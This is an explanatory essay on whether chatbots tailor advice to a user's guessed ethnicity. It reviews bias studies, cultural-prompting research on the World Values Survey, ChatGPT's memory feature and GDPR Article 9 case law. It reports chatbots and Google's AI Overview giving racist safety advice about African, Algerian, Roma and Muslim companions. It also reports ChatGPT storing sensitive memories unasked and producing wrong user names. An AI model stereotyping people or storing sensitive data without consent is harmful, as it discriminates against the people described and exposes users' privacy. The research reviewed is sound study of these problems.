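Wang and colleagues then repeated their questions with two kinds of prompt from earlier laboratory studies. One gave the user a name that people strongly associate with a race and gender, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller. The other added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". Both produced far larger racial differences than the real accounts had. With the added sentence, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of Black users and 6% of White users. Only one of the 400 people who used their own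 ChatGPT accounts, half of whom were Black, got that recommendation.

This is good evidence that staged prompts exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. It fits the small gaps that Neplenbroek and colleagues found when they added questions to real conversations. But a user who asks a chatbot to keep their race in mind is almost asking for a different answer, so the *Black Panther* result is about explicit personalization. The results for names are more relevant to Ngozi, who has never told the chatbot where she comes from.

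Where a cue appears may also matter. Weeber and colleagues found that information about a user had a stronger effect when it appeared in the user's message than when it appeared in the background instructions the model receives first, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. If their result holds for ChatGPT, a name stored in its memory would change answers less than the same name typed into a question.

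### OpenAI's test of names

OpenAI can test many more requests than outside researchers because it has its users' conversations. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), its researchers used 1.1 million English requests that ChatGPT Plus subscribers made in late 2023 and early January 2024. They generated new answers to the first message of each conversation as if ChatGPT had stored a different name for the user. The names were typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White men or women.

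Another model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers without seeing which name had produced which. It had to say whether giving one answer to, say, a Black user and the other to a White user would amount to a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. Some pairs match a stereotype by accident, so the researchers subtracted the cases that ran in the opposite direction:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse.

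In a request for project ideas, "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get the education answer half the time, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 25%, so the net rate is zero. If 60% of women and 40% of men get the education answer, those shares are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

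For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% across random requests, at least for models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was higher when users asked for a story, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and less than 1% for the others. Ratings for race were generally lower than for gender, though slightly higher for travel. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, because a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The researchers found no significant racial differences in the quality of answers.

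The figures for race are less reliable than those for gender. When people rated a sample of the same pairs, their ratings of gender stereotypes correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86. The correlations for racial stereotypes, with each group compared to White users, were 0.75 for Asian users, 0.67 for Black users and only 0.34 for Hispanic users. Because GPT-4o's ratings often differed from people's, a low rate of stereotypes in its ratings is weak evidence that they are rare.

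Harmful gender stereotypes were also about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, which users write themselves. Training had a larger effect. In four models, its later stages reduced stereotypes to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier level. The associations that models learn from web text evidently can affect answers to users, but developers can suppress much of the effect.

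Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name can't capture differences in how groups write or what they ask about. The method also counts only harmful stereotypes. If advice for Ngozi gave a little more weight to her parents' wishes than advice for Emma, GPT-4o might not classify the difference as harmful, and the rate would then exclude it.

### Safety advice about a companion

Eloundou and colleagues use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as distinct from fairness towards other people whom a system judges or describes. A controversy in August 2026 was about those other people.

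Google's search engine often shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its links. When Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary told them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. A French comedian got different advice by changing one word in a search. Google's summary recommended that a woman alone with an Italian enjoy the Italian charm while trusting her intuition, but it gave the number of the police for a woman alone with an Algerian.

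In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, Saliou (2026) extended the comedian's test to three chatbots. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities she tried over several African ones. All three also presented Roma people as dangerous. In *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades a situações de perigo*, Fraga (2026) reports that Google had corrected its search answers by 25 August.

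These answers are discriminatory, but they are not implicit personalization. The person searching stated the companion's origin, so the system didn't have to guess it, and the stereotype was about the companion. Replacing "Italian" with "Algerian" also changes the question, not who is asking it.

The two problems could still overlap. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026) describes getting the alarming answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", while other people reported it for other religions. Mitra, who researches search engines, thinks the results almost certainly vary with the place, the time and the user, and may also vary by chance. If so, some of the variation might depend on who Google takes the user to be, but we can't tell from these searches.

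### What ChatGPT remembers, and what OpenAI says it should

In Wang and colleagues' field study, ChatGPT used a list of saved memories and Gemini used the participant's search history. The researchers asked participants about these features before the 13 questions and again at the end.

| | ChatGPT users | Gemini users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had not known about the feature | 68% | 67% |
| Said at first that they would use it | 91% | 92% |
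| Chose at the end to keep personalization on | 26% | 27% |
| Asked at the end for instructions to turn it off | 26% | 33% |

The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the fall from about nine in ten to about one in four. The first question was a yes or no. The last asked whether people wanted to see instructions for turning personalization off, and the only other options were that they already knew how and would do it themselves, or that they preferred to keep it on. Anyone who was just curious about the instructions was counted as wanting to turn personalization off. The researchers had also told everyone to switch personalization on for the study, so some people may just have been going back to their usual settings.

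Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 238 had saved memories, and more than half of those 238 hadn't known the feature existed. Only 21% agreed to share their memories with the researchers for free, but 44% did so for an extra $0.40. The shared memories included detailed health histories, illegal drug use and information about friends' children. After looking through their saved memories, 23% of users wanted to remove something for privacy reasons, and another 36% said they might.

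Some of what ChatGPT stored or said about people was wrong. One participant reported that nothing in the list was true, including the name. When users had put their name in ChatGPT's settings and then asked for it, ChatGPT replied 39% of the time that it didn't know. It still produced a name for 36 people who had not entered one, and 15 of those names were wrong. If a chatbot has the wrong name for someone, any guess about ethnicity based on that name rests on false information.

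Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The memories came from users, most of them in Europe, who had obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% without being asked. About 7% contained special category data, mostly about health. Ethnicity and race appeared in roughly a dozen memories.

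That number is approximate, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time. About 84% of all the memories rested directly on what the user had said, so the number is not a count of guesses. A typical entry would be closer to "made jollof rice on Sunday" than to "is Nigerian".

When a user shares details that could be useful later, ChatGPT "may save those details as a memory without you needing to ask", according to OpenAI's documentation. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI says it has trained the system to remember sensitive information only if the user explicitly asks. Yet 35 of the 65 people with saved memories had at least one containing special category data. A few may have asked for this, but explicit requests were so rare overall that the training clearly doesn't always work.

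Even if a rule about storage worked, it would not cover a guess about Ngozi that ChatGPT uses in one conversation and never saves. Other rules don't cover her case either. In 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's safety, rights or well-being, but a list of credit cards is advice, and Ngozi makes the decision. Platforms such as Facebook apply stricter rules to housing and credit adverts, but a chatbot's recommendation is not necessarily an advert.

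### Five days of personalized advice

Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a stricter instruction to the model that turned people's questionnaire answers into profiles in their experiment for *Tailored to you*: "Do not guess or infer sensitive attributes; only use what is provided." This was for one experiment, so we can't infer from it how Google's Gemini app treats its users.

The researchers had asked participants about their ethnic identity, but the profile outline omitted it. The outline did include where people grew up, their main childhood language and their cultural influences. For someone who grew up in Enugu speaking Igbo, those details indicate ethnicity about as well as stating it would. The advice model also had instructions to work personal details into its answers without saying that it had them. Participants could therefore get advice shaped by their background without being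 able to tell which facts had shaped it.

In the experiment, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot had the profiles, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had no personal information. Personalization made no measurable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, or to how creepy or appropriate they found it.

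After the first day, people in both personalized groups reported taking less of the advice than people in the third group, with moderate differences of 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. But there were no earlier conversations to summarise that day, so the instruction to personalize may have put people off more than the use of their information did. By the end, both groups were slightly less likely than the third to think it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots. Like the final answers in Wang and colleagues' study, this suggests that experiencing personalization can make people more wary of it.

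Relationship advice is close to what Ngozi wanted when she asked about her parents, but the experiment measured how people responded to the advice. It did not compare the values behind the advice given to different ethnic groups. Wang and colleagues' field study included two questions about ethics. One was whether a teacher could skip a spelling test because the pupils had played soccer at recess, and the other was whether someone could skip a walk because a friend always made him clean up after the dog. Neither involved duty to parents, and the only permitted answers were 1 and 0.

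## Asking a model to answer by the values of a given country

The two ethics questions in Wang and colleagues' field study can't show whether a chatbot would give family duty more weight for Ngozi than for Emma. Most research on models' values leaves users out. Researchers ask a model survey questions about authority, religion or trust and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. Then, in what they call cultural prompting, they tell the model to answer as someone from a certain country would and check whether its answers move closer to that country's.

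### From ten questions to a distance

The usual point of comparison is the World Values Survey, whose researchers have interviewed people around the world since the 1980s. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map is based on ten of its questions, which cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, which national goals matter most, and which qualities children should learn at home. The questions about authority and about children, where obedience is one of the possible answers, come closest to Ngozi's dilemma, but none of the ten covers whether an adult should turn down a job because her parents object.

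The map's horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. To place a respondent, researchers convert each answer into zᵢ, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average answer to that question. They then compute two weighted sums and rescale them to fit the map:

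x = Σ aᵢ · zᵢ and y = Σ bᵢ · zᵢ.

The weights aᵢ and bᵢ come from a statistical method that finds the combinations of answers that capture the most variation. As *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. A model that answers the same ten questions gets a position too, and the distance between model m and country c is

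d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²).

For example, a model at (3, 1) is 2.5 units from a country at (1, −0.5).

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to compare OpenAI's models with 107 countries and territories. The updated paper covers five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. When the prompt described the respondent only as "an average human being" or similar, all five gave answers like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in each country. The table shows how this changed GPT-4o's distance from some of those countries.

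| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Average of all | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming a country in the prompt moved GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's values for 71% of the countries, and GPT-4-turbo's for 81%. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) wrongly summarizes the study as finding a Western lean whatever country the prompt specified, as the figure for Jordan shows. The strangest result was for Finland, where GPT-4o's default answers were almost exactly Finnish but moved far away when the prompt told it to answer as a Finn. A model's default answers can evidently match a country's values even if the model is poor at representing those values when asked to.

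### Repeating the test on newer models

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on five models that anyone can download. Their one-line cultural prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. They also had a program search for better instructions. A language model proposed wordings, and the program kept those that brought the answers closest to the survey. The last column of the table gives the results of one such search, measured on countries not used in the search. The figures for GPT-4o come from Tao and colleagues.

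| Model | No country named | Country named | Prompt found by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country reduced the average distance for every model. The search reduced it further for four of the five models, but for Llama 3.3 the single line naming the country worked better. Eren and colleagues warn that a shorter distance on ten multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee culturally appropriate answers in conversation.

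In the most recent test, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested how well four models know the values of 40 countries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers asked each model how likely each possible answer was in a country's population, instead of having it play an average person. Their map has a different scale from Tao and colleagues', so the distances aren't comparable, but the proportions roughly are. Naming the country removed between 61% and 71% of the average distance, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the older experiment. Some of that improvement may come from the different task, since describing a population is probably easier than impersonating one member of it.

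The models placed Iran most accurately, while Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries they placed worst. Three of the four models put countries too far towards self-expression on average, so some of the Western lean remained even with the country named.

The models' answers were also out of date. For each country, Daryani and colleagues looked for the survey year that best matched the model's answers. On average, that year was between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7 years (Claude) before the country's latest survey, and the latest surveys are at least three years old. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. A model asked to answer as a Nigerian may therefore express values that were typical of Nigeria a decade ago.

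### How stable the answers are

Small changes to a question can change a model's apparent values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries.

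Cultural prompting did badly in their test. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A prompt optimized on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94. By that measure, Indonesians' answers would be a better guide to what Nigerians think than the answers of a model told to answer as a Nigerian. But part of the gap probably comes from the method. National averages tend to lie close together near the middle of a scale, and a model that has to pick one option can't give an average. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the whole spread of answers, which may be one reason their results look so much better.

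Khan and colleagues also revisited an experiment in which GPT-4o had seemed to value human lives differently depending on nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose between two countries each time. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tried to put a number on this instability. They gave Tao and colleagues' ten questions to 12 models, using 30 wordings that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

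NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when the model gets the same prompt repeatedly, σ_prompt is how much it varies between wordings, and σ_culture is how much the models' average answers differ from each other. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), so in those cases there was more noise than signal. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, almost three times the average improvement from cultural prompting with GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved.

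This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models in general lean Western, because σ_culture measures differences between models, not between models and countries. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell in its self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. They couldn't place the other two because those models refused some of the questions. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. But all the questions were in English, so the language may account for some of the lean.

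### Why a country's average says little about one person

Even if a future model matched Nigeria's position on the map exactly, that position would still be an average of answers from Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa respondents, including people who disagree with their parents about most things. It also describes people living in Nigeria, whereas Ngozi lives in Dublin or Chicago and may never have lived anywhere else.

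The map can look more informative about individuals than it is. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's finding that the two axes explain 71% of the variation among societies, but that figure doesn't measure variation within a society. Two neighbours in Lagos can be far apart on both axes. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) placed about 94,000 individuals on the map, but only after each of them had answered the questions.

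A small example shows how much an average leaves out. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people think that adults should put their parents' wishes before their careers, and 40% disagree. A thousand people from that country ask a chatbot for advice. A user counts as misjudged if the advice assumes the view they don't hold.

| What the chatbot assumes | Misjudged users |
| --- | --- |
| The majority view for everyone | 400 |
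| The majority view for a random 60%, the minority view for the rest | 480 |
| Either view, by coin toss | 500 |

The second row comes from 600 × 0.4 + 400 × 0.6 = 480. The chatbot's assumptions there match the national split exactly, so its distance from the country on this question would be zero. Yet it misjudges 80 more people than a chatbot that treats everyone as a member of the majority, and both do only a little better than a coin toss. A low distance is therefore no evidence that a model suits individual users from that country.

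The example so far assumes that the chatbot knows where its users come from. If it has to guess from cues such as a dish they mention, half of its guesses may be wrong, as in the earlier example of a small group. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 users come from places where opinion splits the other way, 40 to 60. If the chatbot assumes that all of them hold the first country's majority view, it misjudges 500 × 0.4 + 500 × 0.6 = 500 people, about as many as if it had picked a view for each user at random.

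A user's country is a better guide to their views when opinion there is lopsided. If 95% of people agreed, a model that assumed the majority view would misjudge only 50 users in 1,000. But people who agree with the majority on one question may not on the next. If the country split 60 to 40 on each of ten unrelated questions, only about six people in 1,000 would hold the majority view on all ten (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). Real answers are correlated, so the true number would be higher, but few people hold the majority view on everything.

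The assumption can harm the users the chatbot misjudges most. Someone who already agrees that parents come first loses little by being told so. Ngozi is considering the job despite her parents' objections, so she may well belong to the 40%, and the chatbot could find out by asking her.

### When Ngozi names the country herself

An instruction to answer as a Nigerian would can reach a model in several ways, which raise different problems. Ngozi might write it herself, for instance by asking how people of her parents' generation in Nigeria would see the job offer. She is asking about other people's views, and she can ignore the answer if it doesn't sound like her family. The model may describe those views inaccurately, particularly if its information about Nigeria is out of date, but it hasn't assumed anything about her own views.

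Tao and colleagues also recommend cultural prompting for the many people who have to write in English at work but don't want to sound as if they hold American values. If Ngozi asks for an email to an older colleague that follows Nigerian conventions of respect, the personalization is explicit, and she can read the draft before she sends it.

### When a developer adapts a chatbot to a country

A developer can also adapt a chatbot for everyone in a country or everyone who uses a language. Ngozi in Dublin would get the Irish version, like her neighbours. The developer doesn't need to guess anyone's ethnicity, although a version for Igbo speakers would come close to sorting people by it. Whether nationality or language counts as ethnic origin is a separate legal question.

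Several governments want AI adapted to their own countries. Tao and colleagues mention a Japanese government project to develop a local counterpart to ChatGPT. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the country's curricula and teaching methods. The company says that governments regularly ask it for such systems, and that most can't build a leading model from scratch.

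The document also limits localization, which may change ChatGPT's language and tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires something to be left out, OpenAI must tell the user in the answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify any information added. OpenAI says that it won't allow any version of its models, including those built with governments, to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, among other things.

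These rules cover facts in detail but values only briefly. Advice that gives more weight to Ngozi's parents changes more than the tone, but it doesn't change any facts. OpenAI also says locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values". A Nigerian version of ChatGPT could therefore probably lean towards family duty without breaking the rule about facts.

A planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates would also test the limits on facts. It would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. One person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. The global version of ChatGPT would stay available, and would notify users when content conflicts with local law, according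 to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*.

OpenAI has promised never to use system messages, the background instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. But the Emirati version would rely on fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model itself, so it could be given a political slant without a system message. The rule about the balance of facts is broader, but it too covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it might not apply if G42 offered the chatbot instead.

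Advice can also vary by language without anyone planning it. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment in which models received the same information about a person in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the person's depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A bilingual user could get different health advice by switching languages and would have no reason to suspect it.

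### When the model guesses

Finally, a model might infer from Ngozi's name and cooking that she is Nigerian and give family duty more weight in its advice without telling her. This implicit personalization combines the weaknesses of the other uses. The model may be wrong about her background, its picture of Nigerian values may be inaccurate or outdated, and Ngozi may not share those values. If she had named the country herself, she would at least know where the advice came from.

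The survey experiments show that models can shift their expressed values when told to. They don't show how often models do this after guessing a user's country from hints, because the prompts either name a country or give no hints about one. The laboratory tests with names and dialects show that hints can change recommendations about food, neighbourhoods or salaries. Hints could plausibly change moral advice too, but this would need testing, for example by sending Ngozi's question about her parents from many accounts that differ only in such hints.

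OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. The new edition also adds a default of following relevant social norms. It isn't obvious which norms are relevant to Ngozi, who might follow Irish norms at work and Nigerian ones with her parents.

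The new edition also makes human agency one of its five values, meaning that models should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. That is a reason to ask Ngozi how much her parents' opinion matters to her, or to set out both sides, instead of guessing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI itself says its models don't yet fully follow the document, as KIberblick notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

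## The Lithuanian official's partner: when a guess is sensitive data under the GDPR

Ngozi has never told the chatbot where her family comes from. The strictest rule that might apply to its guess in Dublin is Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Whether a guess legally "reveals" ethnic origin depends largely on a case about Lithuanian officials and their partners.

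### The declarations on the website

Lithuania required people in the public service to declare their private interests, so that others could spot conflicts. A public body, the Chief Ethics Commission, then put most of each declaration on its website. According to the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the published details included the name of the official's spouse, cohabitee or partner, and transactions worth more than €3,000. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the case number is C-184/20.)

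The man who brought the case ran an organisation that received public money. According to Troy's *Does your spouse's name reveal your sexual orientation?*, he hadn't filed a declaration, the commission found that he had broken the law, and he sued to annul that finding. So the dispute was about details he would have had to publish, including his partner's name.

Lithuanian first names nearly always show gender. If Jonas declares that his partner is Tomas, any reader can infer that Jonas is probably gay or bisexual, even though the declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation. The Lithuanian court asked whether publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data.

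The Lithuanian court also asked whether the GDPR allowed the publication at all. The CJEU held that most of it went too far, because the commission could have written "partner" and listed the partner's interests without giving a name. The commission had argued that it had too few staff to check every declaration, but the judges replied that a shortage of staff can't justify interfering with fundamental rights. They accepted that Lithuania might publish officials' own memberships and larger gifts. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's notes about its users. When choosing Ngozi's dinner, a chatbot can use the note "likes West African food" as well as "Nigerian", and the first note reveals less about her.

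The question about sensitive data depended on how the judges read two words in Article 9, which covers data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, had observed that "revealing" can include deduced facts, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The judges refused to treat the two groups of data differently. They said that the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and that leaving out deduced facts would undermine the extra protection Article 9 provides.

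This makes Ngozi's case easier than the official's. Ethnic origin is in the "revealing" group, where even the narrower reading of the text covered deduced information. In *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the Irish law firm Matheson also reads the ruling as covering information that may reveal racial or ethnic origin. But the court's formal answer was about publishing data on a public website, and a chatbot doesn't publish Ngozi's messages.

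### Wrong, unintended and merely probable guesses

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court applied Article 9 to more than publication. Meta, which owns Facebook, collected data about users' visits to other websites and apps and linked this data to their Facebook accounts. A German court asked about visits to gay dating sites, political parties' websites and health sites. The Court held that collecting, linking and using such data falls under Article 9 if the data can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else.

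Article 9 applies whether or not that information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In the earlier example of a small ethnic group, a system labelled 950 people as members and got 470 of them wrong. Article 9 would protect those 470 people as well as the 480 whom the system labelled correctly. The company could not defend the labels by saying that it only wanted to suggest better dinners.

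In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court dealt with probable inferences. A German pharmacist had sued a competitor who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon that only pharmacies could sell. Customers entered their names, their addresses and the medicines they wanted. Advocate General Szpunar thought that such orders allowed only hypothetical conclusions about anyone's health, since people also buy medicine for relatives or to keep at home. The Court disagreed and held that the orders were health data, because there was "a certain degree of probability" that the medicines were for the customers who ordered them.

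The Court didn't say how probable a guess must be to count as sensitive data, and any fixed figure would have an odd effect. In the earlier example, a guess based on a certain dish was right just over half the time when the group made up 6% of users, but only about 14% of the time when it made up 1%. A rule that covered only guesses more likely to be right than wrong would protect the larger minority but not the smaller one, even though the cue is equally strong for both.

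A court could instead look at how much a cue raises the probability. Here, the cue raises it about eightfold for the larger group and fourteenfold for the smaller. This test would avoid the problem, but it would also treat many guesses that are probably wrong as sensitive data.

The Court returned to false information in *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), where an advert on a Romanian website falsely presented a real woman as offering sexual services. The Court treated the advert as data about her sex life although it was untrue. It also held that the website's operator was a controller, even though somebody else had written the advert. A chatbot company has a weaker argument than that operator for denying that it is a controller, because its own system produces the guess.

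### Two articles to satisfy

A company needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. These include consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, and legitimate interests. The last applies when the processing is necessary for an interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. For special category data, the company also needs an exception from Article 9. Korff (2024) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that a company relying on legitimate interests for such data must satisfy both articles.

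Article 9's ten exceptions don't include contracts or legitimate interests. If Ngozi signs up for a "personalized assistant", the company can't argue that the contract requires it to process her ethnic origin, or that better recommendations outweigh her interest in privacy. Most of the exceptions are for particular situations, such as employment law, medical care, legal claims and research. Checking systems for bias has its own rules. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot will usually have to rely on the user's explicit consent or show that the user has "manifestly made public" the data.

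Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. For explicit consent, she must also expressly state her agreement, for example by ticking a box next to a clear sentence. Continuing to use a website isn't enough.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gives an example in its 2020 guidelines on consent. A company makes ski goggles with corrective lenses and needs customers' prescriptions, which are health data. Since Article 9 has no exception for contracts, the company has to ask for explicit consent. Customers can give it freely because the company also sells standard goggles, which don't require a prescription.

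A chatbot company could similarly ask, "May we work out your ethnic or cultural background from your messages and use it to adapt our answers?" Anyone who declined would get the standard chatbot. A general line in the terms of service about "improving your experience" wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't mention ethnic origin. Many people would probably decline, since few respondents to Wang and colleagues' American survey wanted a chatbot to take their race into account.

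The exception for public data is also narrow. In the Meta case, the Court held that people don't make their interests public just by visiting a website. Clicking "like" or "share" can make them public, but only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that let an unlimited number of people see those clicks. The exception is therefore very unlikely to cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

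If Ngozi gave a radio interview about growing up in an Igbo family, a chatbot company still couldn't treat it as permission to look for signs of her ethnicity in her recipes. The Court considered a similar situation in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay, and he objected when Facebook showed him adverts apparently aimed at gay men. The Court held that even if the remark made his orientation public, it didn't permit Meta to gather and analyse other data about it for personalized advertising. According to Chrysostomides Advocates & Legal Consultants' *Data protection judgment in Case C-446/21*, the Court also held that a social network can't use all the data it has for targeted adverts without limits on time or type.

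### The four routes in Dublin

Ngozi's messages are personal data because they belong to an account with her name on it. Any label the system attaches to the account is personal data too, even if it is an opinion or a mistake.

The company that runs the chatbot is normally the controller, because it decides why and how the system processes Ngozi's messages. If an Irish supermarket offers a recipe assistant that uses a developer's model, the supermarket is usually the controller, and the developer processes the data on its behalf. If the developer also keeps the conversations to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. Ngozi isn't responsible under the GDPR for what she types at home about her dinner.

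The harder questions are whether the data reveal her ethnic origin and, if so, whether an exception applies. The table gives the likely answers for four ways the chatbot might come to suggest egusi soup.

| Route | Do the data reveal ethnic origin? | Is there an exception? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ngozi writes that she is Nigerian and wants to cook something from home | Probably | Explicit consent, if the company has told her enough |
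| Her phone is set to English (Ireland) | No | None needed |
| Her phone is set to Igbo | Probably | Only with explicit consent |
| The model picks up cues in one conversation | Disputed | Only with explicit consent, if Article 9 applies |
| The system stores the label "Nigerian" | Yes, in most cases | Only with explicit consent |

The problem in the first row is the word "Nigerian". Article 9 doesn't list nationality, and someone can be a Nigerian citizen without belonging to any of the country's ethnic groups. But when a woman with an Igbo first name asks for food "from home", her message also reveals something about her ethnicity.

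She has also practically asked the company to use that fact, which comes close to explicit consent. A lawyer might object that she hasn't seen the information the GDPR requires, such as the purposes of the processing. The company can solve this by explaining, when she opens the account, how it handles sensitive details that users choose to share. Even then, her request for a recipe doesn't permit the company to use her origin when she asks about neighbourhoods a month later.

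Stored notes are a problem for companies even when they contain no labels. "Made jollof rice on Sunday" reveals little in an anonymous list of recipes. In an account that also contains the name Ngozi and the idiom "I'm coming", it supports a similar deduction to the one supported by the name Tomas in Jonas's declaration. Dash and colleagues found few ChatGPT memories about ethnicity or race, but they would probably have counted more if they had included memories from which someone could deduce it.

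In the Meta case, the Court held that if a company collects ordinary and sensitive data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 applies to the whole set. A chat history mixes the two, since people write about their health, their beliefs and their shopping in the same message.

### A guess that nobody records

Suppose the chatbot stores no label, but while it processes Ngozi's request, some of its activations (lists of numbers inside the model) correspond to "Nigerian user". It suggests egusi soup and then discards the numbers. Has the company processed data that reveal her ethnic origin?

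The wording of the GDPR suggests the answer is yes. "Processing" includes any operation on personal data, however brief and whether or not a human looks at the data. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández also used probes to show that the activations can contain readable information about a user. In *Lindenapotheke*, the Court found it enough that someone could draw conclusions about customers' health from their orders, without proof that the pharmacist had done so.

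The argument may not depend on the activations. If Ngozi's name, idiom and cooking together reveal her ethnic origin, the company is already processing data that reveals it when it receives her messages. By that reasoning, a supermarket that delivers palm oil and ground egusi to a customer called Ngozi is also processing such data, as is a dentist's receptionist who writes her name in a diary. Few people would want either to ask for explicit consent.

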